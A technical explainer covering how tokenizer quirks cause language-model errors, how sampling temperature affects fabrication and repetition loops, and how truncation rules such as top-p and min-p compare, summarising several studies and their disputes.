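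Newer models still make these errors when they answer directly. In tests by Tang and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, could repeat but not spell 6,822 of its tokens, and could repeat and spell another 5,745 but not count their characters. Together these tokens make up about 5% of its vocabulary, and many are fragments that people rarely write alone. Larger models do better with the same tokenizer. Llama 3.1 8B failed at least one of the three tasks on 17.17% of tokens, compared with 12.38% for the 70B version.

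The researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning and limited all answers to 64 tokens. A model that reasons first can write a word out letter by letter, which puts each letter in its own token, and a model with a calculator doesn't need to do the sum itself. Such systems probably fail less often.

### How well models cope with unusual splits

Despite these cases, a model doesn't necessarily depend on the exact tokens it trained on. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 20 benchmarks by splitting the words of each prompt in ways the tokenizer never would, such as "cat" into "c" and "at". The table gives the share of its normal performance that each instruction-tuned model kept.

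| Model | Random splits | One character per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models that scored higher to begin with lost less. All three are small, so today's leading models may lose even less, but the experiment doesn't cover them.

Base models did far worse. Given a recipe request split into single characters, one began its reply "I aam glade tio hear", which shows that it had understood the request to some extent. Zheng and colleagues suggest that unusual splits look like misspellings to a network. A base model continues the text with similar misspellings, whereas a tuned model writes its answer as a separate turn and need not match the user's spelling. When they varied the tuning procedure on a small Llama model, they found that this separation of turns was the key factor in the better performance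 of tuned models.

Alqahtani and colleagues argue that the choice of tokenizer still matters. They attribute the small differences found in some comparisons to overlap, since most tokenizers keep over 90% of common words whole. They expect a poor choice to do more harm in specialised fields and in languages with complex word forms. Zheng and colleagues tested models on mostly English benchmarks, so their results don't rule this out.

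### Prompts that end in the middle of a token

Suppose a program prompts a base model with "The capital of Australia is Can". The tokenizer may well encode the unfinished word as the token " Can". But if " Canberra" is a single token, the training text rarely contained " Can" followed by "berra". The likely continuations are then those that follow the complete word "Can", and "berra" gets a low probability even if the network has learned the right capital.

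A space at the end of a prompt can also cause errors. Tokenizers usually attach a space to the word after it, so a final space becomes a separate token, which rarely appears mid-sentence in the training text.

Token healing fixes this by removing the last token, " Can", from the prompt and having the network predict that position again, allowing only tokens whose text starts with " Can". Suppose the network gives " Canberra" a probability of 0.60, " Canada" 0.004 and " Can" 0.001, with the rest going to tokens that don't fit, including 0.20 to " Sydney". The probabilities of the three allowed tokens add up to 0.605, so " Canberra" ends up with 0.60/0.605, or about 99%.

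Removing a single token isn't always enough. If the prompt ends in "Canb", the tokenizer may produce " Can" and "b". Removing only "b" leaves " Can" in place, so the model still can't generate " Canberra" as a single token. The software has to remove every token back to the start of the word.

This problem mainly affects programs that continue a text directly, such as code completion tools, or that write the first words of an answer for the model. In a chatbot, an unfinished word is unlikely to cause it, because the chat template closes the user's turn before the answer starts. Healing also can't correct what the network has learned. If the prompt ended with a space instead of "Can", " Sydney" would also fit and keep its share of the probability.

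### When the output has no matching token

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has no seahorse emoji. In 2025, people noticed that asking a chatbot for one could start a loop in which the model generated a claim that the emoji existed, a different animal, an apology and then another attempt.

*Is there a seahorse emoji?*, a blog post, quotes Brian Huang's explanation of why a model asked for a seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist, produces a different animal. The network compares a list of numbers with every token to produce the logits. For an emoji that exists, such as a fish, this list combines something like "fish" with something like "emoji", and a matching output is available. No output matches "seahorse" and "emoji" together, so the highest score goes to something similar, such as a horse or a fish. Once the wrong animal is in the text, an apology or another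 attempt becomes a likely continuation.

Emojis usually take more than one token. *When Smiley Turns Hostile* (2025), a study of how emojis affect model safety, tested 1,393 emojis on several tokenizers and found that the GPT-4o and Llama 3 tokenizers split over 97% of them. Many emojis share their first bytes, so a model asked for an animal that has no emoji may begin writing one before it reaches the bytes that specify the animal.

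The lack of a matching output explains why the model produces the wrong animals, but not why it claims that the emoji exists. Theia Vogel's 2025 analysis, as quoted in the blog post *llms and the seahorse emoji*, offers two possible reasons. Many people believe the emoji exists and say so in the training text, or the model may generalise from the many sea animals that do have one. Either way, the claim would be an ordinary fabrication from the trained network, and a different tokenizer would not fix it. A model that had learned to answer "there isn't one" would never enter the loop.

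The tokens in a model's output can also change when software converts them to text and back, as often happens between the turns of a conversation. With the toy vocabulary from earlier, a model might produce "c" and "ar", which the tokenizer would encode as the single token "car" in the next turn. Zheng and colleagues found that models consistently produced the normal tokens even after prompts that were split in unusual ways, so such changes should be rare, and tuned models should mostly handle them.

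When an answer reaches its length limit partway through an emoji, the bytes produced so far don't form a complete character, so many programs display a replacement symbol. If that symbol goes back into the conversation, the original bytes are lost.

Land and Bartolo used the same round trip as a test, decoding each token to text and encoding it again to see whether the same token came back. In Cohere's Command R models, over 1,400 emoji tokens that developers had added by hand were untrained and also failed this test, so no ordinary text could produce them. Inference engines can also change the token sequence, for instance by adding a start-of-text token without notice.

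### Which of these errors produce false facts?

Glitch tokens can produce fabrications. The answer about the fort-building game is specific, fluent and false, and splitting the name differently corrects it. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and asked the models about things whose names contained them. GlitchPatch raised the share of relevant answers from 43.7% to 69.3%. The grader, GPT-5.6-Terra, judged only whether an answer was relevant to the thing named, so an answer about the right subject with a wrong date could still pass.

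But these tokens seldom matter in ordinary questions. Only 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks contained one. Across all ten models, GlitchPatch replaced tokens in 489 cases. The result improved in five, worsened in two and stayed the same in the rest.

Unusual splits can also cause factual errors, but this depends heavily on the model. Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 both scored 70.0% on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test. With random splits, Qwen's score fell by 1 point and OLMo's by 22.2. The random splits disrupted the whole prompt, whereas a trailing space or an unfinished word affects only its end. These boundary errors are more likely to produce an odd word or a broken sentence than a false claim.

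Mistakes in spelling and counting letters rarely mislead anyone about anything but the text itself. Wrong sums are more serious, because a wrong total in a budget looks just like a correct one.

The tokenizer is unlikely to be the reason a model invents a court case or gives a false birthday for a little-known person. Such names and dates usually consist of common tokens, and the network would lack the right information however the tokenizer split them. When an answer about an unusual name seems to concern something else entirely, asking again with a space or hyphen in the name can help show whether the tokenizer is the cause. A single changed answer is weak evidence, because any rewording can change the output when two answers are almost equally likely. The tokenizer becomes a likely cause if several variants produce the same answer and only the original spelling produces a different one.

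## Does a lower temperature reduce fabrication?

A lower temperature makes the model's leading answer more likely, whether or not that answer is true. The common advice to set the temperature to zero when accuracy matters therefore works only to the extent that the model ranks true answers first.

### How temperature shifts the odds

Suppose a question has three possible answers, each one token long, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at T = 1. Dividing the logits by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so they add up to 1. At T = 0.5 this means squaring the probabilities, which gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. These add up to 0.38, so the probability of the most likely answer rises to 0.25/0.38, or about 0.66, and that of the second falls to about 0.24. The table shows the chance of a right answer in two cases.

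| Right answer's rank | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (0.5 at T = 1) | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Second (0.3 at T = 1) | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0 |

How a lower temperature affects the score on a whole test depends on how often the model ranks the right answer first. If the right answer comes first in 60 of 100 questions and second in the other 40, the score rises from about 42 at T = 1 to 60 with greedy decoding. If it comes first in only 30 and second in the other 70, the score falls from about 36 to 30.

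A calibrated model always does at least as well with greedy decoding as with sampling on questions like these. If it gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, greedy decoding is right 50% of the time, while sampling at T = 1 is right 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time. But post-training tends to make models overconfident, which weakens this argument for the chatbots people use. Overconfidence also makes temperature matter less. If the leading answer has a probability of 0.98, switching from T = 1 to greedy decoding changes only about two draws in a hundred.

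Temperature acts on individual tokens, though, and an answer can begin with any of several tokens. In the cathedral question from Yeom and colleagues, the correct openings "Saint", "St" and "C" had a combined probability of 0.49, compared with 0.312 for the wrong "Mos". Setting T = 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, and the squares of the three correct openings add up to 0.090, compared with 0.097 for "Mos". The wrong answer therefore moves ahead of the right one, even though a lower temperature can't change the order of any two tokens.

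Even when a question has no true answer, a lower temperature can increase or reduce fabrication, because the model can also abstain. Suppose a question concerns a person who doesn't exist, and the model assigns "I don't know" a probability of 0.4. If a single invented answer has the other 0.6, greedy decoding always fabricates, while sampling at T = 1 abstains 40% of the time. If the 0.6 is instead split evenly among 60 invented answers, greedy decoding always abstains, and lowering T from 1 to 0.5 cuts fabrication from 60% to about 4%.

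### Tests on short factual questions

Renze (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, gave nine models a multiple-choice exam under five prompting techniques and varied the temperature from 0 to 1.6. Changes between 0 and 1.0 had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. This was an early challenge to the belief that low temperatures make models more accurate, but it is weak evidence about fabrication because the models only had to choose from the answers provided.

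A more recent experiment made models recall facts without any documents or search. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 questions about obscure details on which published sources disagree. For example, some sources say that Mother Teresa was born on 26 August 1910 and others say 27 August. The prompt asked models to give every value they knew. Recall was complete if a model gave all the documented values and no wrong one, and failed if it gave none of them or added a wrong one.

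The researchers ran four open-weight models at T = 0 and T = 1 and kept everything else the same.

| Model | Complete, T = 1 | Complete, T = 0 | Failed, T = 1 | Failed, T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16.00% | 15.81% | 27.79% | 26.69% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.66% | 20.93% | 23.03% | 22.67% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.67% | 22.49% | 24.41% | 23.03% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.79% | 11.33% | 29.52% | 30.44% |

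Complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point in every model. Pan and colleagues found no significant difference using a paired test, which compares the number of questions where the result improved with the number where it got worse. Individual answers could still have changed, as long as the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Failed recall is closer to fabrication, though it also includes "I don't know" responses and responses with no usable answer. The rate of failed recall fell slightly at T = 0 in three models and rose in the fourth. The largest change was 1.4 percentage points, on a failure rate of about 24%. A test of this size could miss a difference of about a point, so T = 0 may still help slightly, but most of the failures had another cause.

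*Evaluating the Impact of Temperature and Instruction Strategies on Hallucination* (Kabakuş, 2026) also found that temperature mattered little. It tested three small models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and the instructions in the prompt had a much larger effect. A lower temperature should not correct a misconception, since the false answer is the one people most often write. Even with the best prompting method, the answers' average word-overlap score against the reference texts was only 0.19 out of 1, so the experiment is weak evidence about small differences in accuracy.

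### An experiment in which accuracy could only fall

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, got a seemingly opposite result. They tested GPT-4o-mini and four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion weights on three sets of factual questions. They asked each question ten times at each temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, in steps of 0.2. Accuracy fell steadily in every model as the temperature rose, and the Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases.

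But the researchers selected 1,000 questions for each model and dataset, all of which the model had answered correctly at T = 0. Accuracy therefore started at 100% and could not rise. This selection also excluded confident wrong answers, where a higher temperature might have helped.

In the earlier example of 100 questions, this selection exaggerates the loss in accuracy at T = 1. Greedy decoding gets 60 questions right, and only 30 of those are still right at T = 1, so a test restricted to those 60 would show a loss of 50%. But the model also gets 12 of the other 40 right at T = 1, so its score on the full test falls from 60 to 42, a loss of 30%. A test restricted to the 40 questions that greedy decoding got wrong would show accuracy rising with temperature.

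This design suits the question Fastowski and colleagues were asking, which was how firmly a model holds facts it can already produce. For each fact they recorded a breaking temperature, the first setting at which fewer than half of the ten answers were right. Names of people and groups tended to break at lower temperatures than numbers and places. The researchers suggest that this is because names take more tokens, which gives more chances to sample a wrong one. The model's uncertainty at T = 0 predicted the breaking temperature only moderately well, with an average correlation of −0.48 for most models and −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini.

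Their result is compatible with Renze's, although they present it as a contradiction. Renze found no effect at temperatures up to 1.0 on a full set of questions, while they tested temperatures up to 2.0 and only used questions the model initially answered correctly. Their experiment is good evidence that high temperatures make a model misstate facts it knows, but it can't show whether a lower temperature reduces the total number of false answers.

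### Questions about documents

The largest experiment on temperature and fabrication comes from JV Roig of Kamiwaza AI, a company that sells systems for answering questions about a business's documents. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), Roig tested 35 open-weight models with 1 billion to 480 billion weights. He ran each one eight times at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, and processed 172 billion tokens in the whole study.

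Roig filled a database with invented people, organisations and facts, then used templates to turn it into documents. The right answers are therefore known in advance, no model can have seen the documents in training, and a program can mark the answers without another language model. Some questions asked for a fact from one document, while others required adding up or comparing facts across several. The rest were trick questions about entities that appear nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document leaves out. The model should decline to answer these, and any specific answer is a fabrication.

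All 35 models answered questions about collections of 32,000 tokens, while 26 also handled 128,000 tokens and 11 handled 200,000. Some models ran on more than one type of hardware, which gave 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. For each combination, Roig recorded whether T = 0 or a higher temperature gave the best result.

| Measure | T = 0 best | A higher temperature best |
|---|---|---|
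| Accuracy on all questions | 54 | 36 |
| Accuracy on single-document questions | 42 | 48 |
| Accuracy on questions across documents | 51 | 39 |
| Lowest fabrication on trap questions | 42 | 48 |

A temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of combinations, while a higher temperature gave the least fabrication in 53%. Roig concludes from the 53% figure that setting the temperature to zero can increase fabrication for most models.

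That conclusion is stronger than the table allows, because the right-hand column pools three settings against one. If temperature had no effect and each setting were equally likely to come out best, T = 0 would be best in about 22 of the 90 combinations. It was best in 42 on fabrication and 54 on accuracy, more than the other three settings averaged. But if fabrication rose or fell steadily with temperature in each combination, the best setting would always be 0 or 1.0, and 42 wins for T = 0 would suggest that fabrication rose with temperature in nearly half of the combinations and fell in the rest. The table doesn't show how the other 48 wins divide among 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, so we can't tell which description is better. Either way, the table gives no general reason to raise the temperature to reduce fabrication.

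The size of the effect matters more than the number of wins, and it was small for most models. The median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 percentage points at 32,000 tokens. Some models had larger gaps, such as Llama 3.1 405B at 7.9 points. Temperature had a larger effect on questions across several documents, where gaps reached 11.9 points.

Roig also reports each model's fabrication rate at two settings, the one that gave the best overall accuracy and the one that gave the least fabrication. At 32,000 tokens, the two rates differ by less than 1 percentage point for 28 of the 35 models. The largest difference is for Llama 3.1 70B, which fabricated answers to 53.0% of trap questions at the first setting and 49.5% at the second. Someone who had already tuned the temperature for accuracy would therefore gain little by tuning it again to reduce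 fabrication. These differences may overstate the effect of temperature, since Roig also picked the better hardware in each case.

The choice of model made a far larger difference than temperature. With each model at its best temperature, fabrication rates ranged from 1.2% for GLM 4.5 to 78.3% for Granite 4.0 H Tiny. Context length also made a large difference. GLM 4.6, again at its best temperature, fabricated answers to 7.0% of trap questions at 32,000 tokens and 69.5% at 200,000. Trap questions are more common in tests than in office work, so these percentages don't predict how often an ordinary answer would be false.

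All the questions were in English, and nobody has yet repeated the study with another method. The data are still strong evidence that lowering the temperature alone does not greatly reduce fabrication, because the effect was small across models that differed widely in other ways.

### Endless repetition at temperature zero

Temperature had a much clearer effect on another kind of failure. In long contexts, some models generated text without stopping, most often at T = 0. Roig counted every response that hit the maximum length. He attributes these failures to endless generation, though the count may include a few answers that were merely long. These are five of the ten most affected cases.

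| Model and length of documents | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507), 200,000 tokens | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B, 200,000 tokens | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

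The study's most striking figure comes from the last row, where loops were 48 times as frequent at T = 0 as at T = 1.0. The ratio is so high because loops almost disappeared at T = 1.0, and the difference was only about 2.5 responses per hundred. Llama 3.1 8B had a ratio of only 7, but it looped in 12 more responses per hundred at T = 0 than at T = 1.0. At 32,000 tokens, most models hardly looped at any temperature.

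Greedy decoding can't leave a loop while repetition remains the most probable continuation. Suppose a model has just repeated a sentence and the text could change direction at only one point, where the model gives a probability of 0.9 to repeating the sentence again and 0.1 to something new. Greedy decoding repeats the sentence until it reaches the length limit. At T = 1, the chance of still being in the loop after 20 more rounds is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At T = 0.5, the probability of repeating rises to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988, and the chance of still being in the loop after 20 rounds rises to about 78%. In practice, escape may get harder with every round because the model has more repeated text to continue.

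This calculation suggests that a slightly higher temperature may not be enough to prevent loops, and Roig's measurements support this. In nine of his ten most affected cases, a temperature of 0.4 left more than half of the loops that occurred at T = 0. Roig recommends 0.4 or 0.7 for systems that need reliable answers, but by his figures 0.7 is better where loops are the main concern. He also suggests testing a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens already used and might prevent loops without the disadvantages of a higher temperature.

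Fabrications are harder to detect than loops. A reader can see that a page of identical sentences is broken, and software can detect that a response has hit its length limit and try again, but an invented contract date can look just like a real one. Raising the temperature to avoid a few loops would therefore be a mistake if it clearly increased fabrication, but with most models the effect on fabrication is too small to force this choice.

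### Hardware, and an exception that probably came from software

Roig pooled results from several machines, so he first checked whether the hardware affected them. He ran the models on NVIDIA and AMD graphics chips and Intel's Gaudi3 accelerators, using the vLLM inference engine on all of them.

Seven models ran on both the NVIDIA and AMD chips with 32,000 tokens at T = 0. Each model's overall accuracy differed by 0.24 to 0.94 percentage points between the chips, and for the six models where Roig compares the effects, temperature made a larger difference than hardware. Fabrication rates differed by up to 2.6 points, but two identical NVIDIA servers running the same model differed by almost as much (24.0% and 21.6%). The Intel machine, which he compared at T = 1.0, had similar accuracy to the others. These results suggest that the make of chip has little effect on average accuracy, but they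 don't show that the machines gave the same answer to each question.

DeepSeek V3.1 was the exception. At 32,000 tokens, its fabrication rate on the NVIDIA servers rose gradually with temperature, from 6.35% to 8.43%. On the AMD servers, it was 14.38% at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. The difference between the servers disappeared with longer documents, and no other model showed a comparable one.

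Roig suspects the software, because the AMD servers used a version of vLLM built in October 2025 and the NVIDIA servers used one downloaded that December. He had seen the opposite pattern before, when DeepSeek V3.1 scored lower on NVIDIA chips, and that difference disappeared once he used matching versions of vLLM. The identical rates at three temperatures also look more like a software fault than normal variation, because changing the temperature should change at least a few answers. He didn't rerun the AMD tests with the newer version, so the cause remains unproven.

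If he is right, an outdated engine roughly doubled the fabrication rate of one of the best models in the study, while varying the temperature across the whole range changed the rate by only about 2 points on the NVIDIA servers. Someone who had tested DeepSeek V3.1 only on the AMD machines would have found that it fabricates often regardless of temperature, and would have had no reason to suspect the engine.

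### Long answers

The longer an answer is, the more chances there are to sample a bad token. Suppose that at each position one bad token has a probability of 0.002 and a good one has 0.998. At T = 1, the chance of sampling at least one bad token in a 500-token answer is 63%. At T = 0.5, the bad token's probability at each position falls to about 0.000004, and the chance for the whole answer falls to about 0.2%. A lower temperature should therefore prevent many sampling errors in long text, though truncation can remove the same unlikely tokens. It doesn't prevent a false statement when that statement is the continuation to which the model assigns the highest probability.

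*Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models, each with about 7 billion weights, on long answers to medical questions. The models received each question with the relevant source text. The researchers broke each answer into simple factual statements and compared these with the statements in a reference answer. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

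For Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral, the average score changed by less than 0.02 between T = 0 and T = 1.0. Falcon-7B's score fell much more, from 0.60 to 0.47 on the consumer health questions and from 0.45 to 0.39 on questions drawn from medical research. Arumugam and colleagues list Falcon separately from the three instruction-tuned models. If they used a base version, its flatter probabilities could explain why it lost more at high temperatures. All four models did slightly better at T = 0.3 than at T = 0 on one set of questions, and slightly worse on the other.

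Larger models also seem less sensitive to temperature when they write summaries. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2025) varied the temperature from 0.1 to 1.9 for a range of older models. The summary scores of models with 40 to 80 billion weights varied by at most about 4% in relative terms, compared with up to 89% for models with 6 to 13 billion. However, the larger models' translation scores still varied by up to 77%. The summary score measures how much of the wording matches an expert's summary, so a summary that got one important number wrong could still score well.

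*Grounded Optimization* (2026) tested for errors more directly by having GPT-4.1-nano rewrite personal documents at four temperatures. A detector found 62 errors at T = 0 and 45 at T = 1.0, but the number of errors varied so much between documents that the difference may be chance. When the researchers added safeguards against unsupported claims, the detector found fewer errors at T = 0 (three) than at T = 1.0 (six). It classed only one of the errors in the first comparison as a fabrication, so the experiment gives little information about invented facts.

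None of these experiments fact-checked every claim in long answers from a leading 2026 model. The evidence is therefore weaker for long answers than for short facts, particularly for biographies and reports, where one answer may mix well-known facts with others the model never learned.

### Temperature for reasoning models

A reasoning model generates long working before its answer, so it has more chances to fall into a loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested several open-weight reasoning models on problems from a school mathematics contest and found that all the models looped at low temperatures. Smaller models looped more than larger ones from the same family, and most models looped more on harder problems.

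The problem was particularly severe in models trained by distillation, where a small "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher". With greedy decoding, the student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher hardly looped. The paper attributes this to small errors by the student that are correlated from one step to the next. When the student returns to a similar point in its working, it tends to favour the same wrong step, and greedy decoding takes that step every time.

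These loops depend on the task as well as the temperature. Pan and colleagues left the reasoning settings unchanged when they compared T = 0 with T = 1, and counted unfinished responses as failures. Three of the four models still had slightly fewer failures at T = 0, so loops can't have been common on their factual questions.

The researchers used what they describe as the recommended settings for most of the open-weight models in their main tests. The temperature was 1.0 for Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS, and 0.6 for OLMo, in most cases with some truncation. A user of one of these models has little reason to set the temperature to zero for factual accuracy, since the ElephantBench comparison showed no clear benefit and the model may get stuck in a loop on a hard problem.

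Users can't change the temperature of some closed models, such as Claude Opus 4.8. The open-weight results suggest that this restriction makes little difference to accuracy on short facts, but nobody outside the companies can run the same comparison on these models.

### Choosing a setting

For short facts, varying the temperature between 0 and 1 is unlikely to change a current model's overall error rate by more than a few percentage points. Zero is a reasonable choice when the documents are short and the model doesn't loop, because it stops the model from drawing a wrong answer when it ranks the right one first, though it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday. Above 1, models, especially small ones, start to get facts wrong that they would otherwise get right.

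For long answers, a moderate temperature such as 0.7 makes more sense, particularly with long documents or extended reasoning. It makes very unlikely tokens rarer while leaving enough randomness to help the model escape from a repetitive loop. Most of the remaining false claims will be ones to which the model assigns a fairly high probability, and someone has to check them against a source at any temperature.

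Because models differ, the most useful test is to run the same real questions several times at two or three temperatures. The test should include some questions the documents can't answer, and separate counts of wrong answers, refusals and cut-off responses. A single accuracy score might not show that a setting produces fewer loops but more invented answers.

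## How do truncation, search and format rules change the answer?

Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer, while truncation removes them before sampling. If tokens that would spoil the text hold 0.1% of the probability at each step, a 500-token answer has about a 39% chance of including at least one. Truncation that cuts their share to 0.01% lowers that chance to about 5%.

### How three rules cut the tail

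The thousands of unlikely tokens form the tail of the distribution. A truncation rule has only the probabilities to go on, so it can't tell directly which tokens are unsuitable. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens and top-p a fixed share of the probability. Min-p, a newer rule, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction b of the top token's:

keep token i if p_i ≥ b × p_max

Common values of b are 0.05 and 0.1. The table shows what each rule keeps from two hypothetical distributions. In the peaked distribution, three suitable tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.04 and 0.02, and 400 unsuitable ones have 0.0001 each. In the flat distribution, 20 suitable tokens have 0.045 each and 1,000 unsuitable ones have 0.0001 each.

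| Rule | Peaked distribution | Flat distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 3 suitable, 7 unsuitable | 10 suitable |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 3 suitable | 20 suitable, 500 unsuitable |
| Min-p, b = 0.1 | 1 suitable | 20 suitable |

Top-k keeps seven unsuitable tokens in the peaked case, but together they have less than a 0.1% chance of selection. Top-p does more harm in the flat case, where the suitable tokens total only 0.90. To reach 0.95, it also keeps 500 unsuitable tokens, which together have about a 5% chance of selection. Min-p removes every unsuitable token in both cases, because they all fall below its threshold, which is 0.09 in the peaked case and 0.0045 in the flat case.

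This example favors min-p because it has a wide gap in probability between suitable and unsuitable tokens. Min-p still discards two suitable tokens in the peaked case, and if one of them began the correct answer, the model could no longer give that answer.

Truncation rules differ most at high temperatures, which flatten every distribution. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced min-p, gives the example of a sentence about rainbows that ends "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". The model gave "light" a probability of 98.3% at T = 1 but 34.4% at T = 3. At T = 3, top-p still allowed "water" and "moisture", each with a 3% to 4% chance, while min-p left only "light" and "sunlight". Min-p prevented a false statement, but the high temperature had created most of the risk.

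*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) shows that raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the number of tokens kept by top-p at p = 0.9 from 2 to about 90,000, while the number kept by min-p at b = 0.1 rose from 1 to 14. These counts are for software that applies temperature before truncation, as vLLM and SGLang do by default. The inference engine llama.cpp truncates first, so the same settings can keep different tokens there.

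### Does truncation make answers more accurate?

Truncation mainly helps models that a high temperature disrupts. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested thirteen open-weight models on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro). When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3 without truncation, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10.

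At temperature 1.3, the share of the six fragile models' responses that hit the length limit or contained no usable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, but the models didn't give more wrong answers. By this report's definitions, that is corruption, not fabrication. Every truncation rule that La Rosa tried on fragile models improved accuracy at 1.3, and the best one always brought it back to within six points of its level at 0.7.

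On six models that held their accuracy, no truncation rule clearly beat plain sampling at temperature 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain was 3.3 points, but each test had only 50 questions, so a true gain of up to 9 points remains possible. Swapping the order of temperature and truncation changed accuracy by at most 4 points at these temperatures.

Truncation probably has little effect on fabrication, because all three rules keep the top token. If the model ranks a false answer first, truncation raises that answer's probability. For example, if the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.60 and the right answer, "Canberra", 0.05, min-p with b = 0.1 sets a threshold of 0.06 and removes "Canberra".

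*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit when models are asked to pick numbers at random. The models strongly favoured a few numbers, and varying the temperature, top-p and top-k over wide ranges did not remove the bias.

### The dispute over min-p

The min-p paper, one of the highest-scoring submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR 2025, claims that min-p improves both the quality and the diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. With Mistral 7B at T = 1.5, min-p solved 18.4% of the GSM8K problems and top-p solved 0.7%. At T = 0.7, however, top-p solved 36.1% and min-p 35.2%. Lowering the temperature therefore improved accuracy on these problems more than switching from top-p to min-p did.

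The paper's other main benchmark, GPQA, consists of hard science questions with four options each. At T = 3, min-p scored 24.6% and top-p 0.5%. Guessing scores 25% on average, and Mistral 7B stayed below 30% under every rule. The result is good evidence that min-p kept the model's answers readable, but it shows almost nothing about whether the model got the science right.

In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence and rejected the paper's conclusions. They found that Nguyen and colleagues had left the scores for plain sampling out of the study with human raters, a third of all the scores collected. They ran twelve tests of whether raters had scored min-p above plain sampling or top-p. Five were significant at the 5% level, but only one remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

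*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* also tested nine models on GSM8K, each in base and tuned versions, at 31 temperatures, using about 6,000 GPU hours. Each truncation rule was tried with the same number of settings, because a rule with more tries is more likely to get a high score by chance. Under these conditions, min-p did no better than the other rules. According to Schaeffer's (2025) blog post of the same name, the choice of rule made little difference for 15 of the 18 versions, and top-p did better for the other three. After Nguyen and colleagues objected to the prompt format, a rerun gave nearly the same results, except that min-p did better for two Gemma models.

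Nguyen and colleagues replied by revising their paper. They withdrew their claim that 54,000 software projects used min-p, because the search behind it had returned many false matches. They also raised top-p's reported score in a creative-writing comparison from 50.07% to 50.43%, against 52.01% for min-p. They kept their conclusions and added a second human study, which they say reinforces the first. Schaeffer and colleagues think the second study weakens the case for min-p, because min-p led only in conditions where all the scores were lower than they could have been.

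Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a fair comparison. Nguyen and colleagues compare the rules at the same temperature, arguing that users choose a temperature first. Their critics compare each rule at its best settings. Both results can be true. La Rosa's experiment supports this reading, since truncation made text much better at high temperatures but added little where the model already worked well. For a writer who wants a temperature of 2 for variety, min-p may be a sensible choice. For factual work, the critics' comparison is more useful because the user can lower the temperature. Neither side measured how often the text contained invented facts.

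Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) explain in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* why such disputes are hard to settle. Most truncation rules keep the top tokens down to some cutoff, so at any step one of two rules keeps every token the other keeps. If both use the same random draws, they produce identical text until a draw lands on a token that only one of them keeps. With a small Qwen3 model, min-p and top-p produced different text within 1,024 tokens in 93.5% of answers. Yet different text often led to the same answer, and in eight comparisons where the researchers also measured accuracy, the rules differed by at most 2.4 percentage points.

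Detecting a one-point difference in accuracy takes an estimated 8 to 32 answers per question on three common benchmarks, and about 210 per question on AIME 2025, a set of 30 contest problems. A published advantage of a point or two from a single run is therefore weak evidence that one rule is better.

### Tightening top-p as a sentence proceeds

Lee and colleagues designed a truncation rule specifically for factual accuracy in 2022. They argued that randomness does more damage late in a sentence, where the words already written leave fewer true continuations. "She was" can continue in many ways, but "She was born in the city of" has only one true ending. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, lowers the top-p threshold with each token and resets it at the start of the next sentence:

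p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t − 1))

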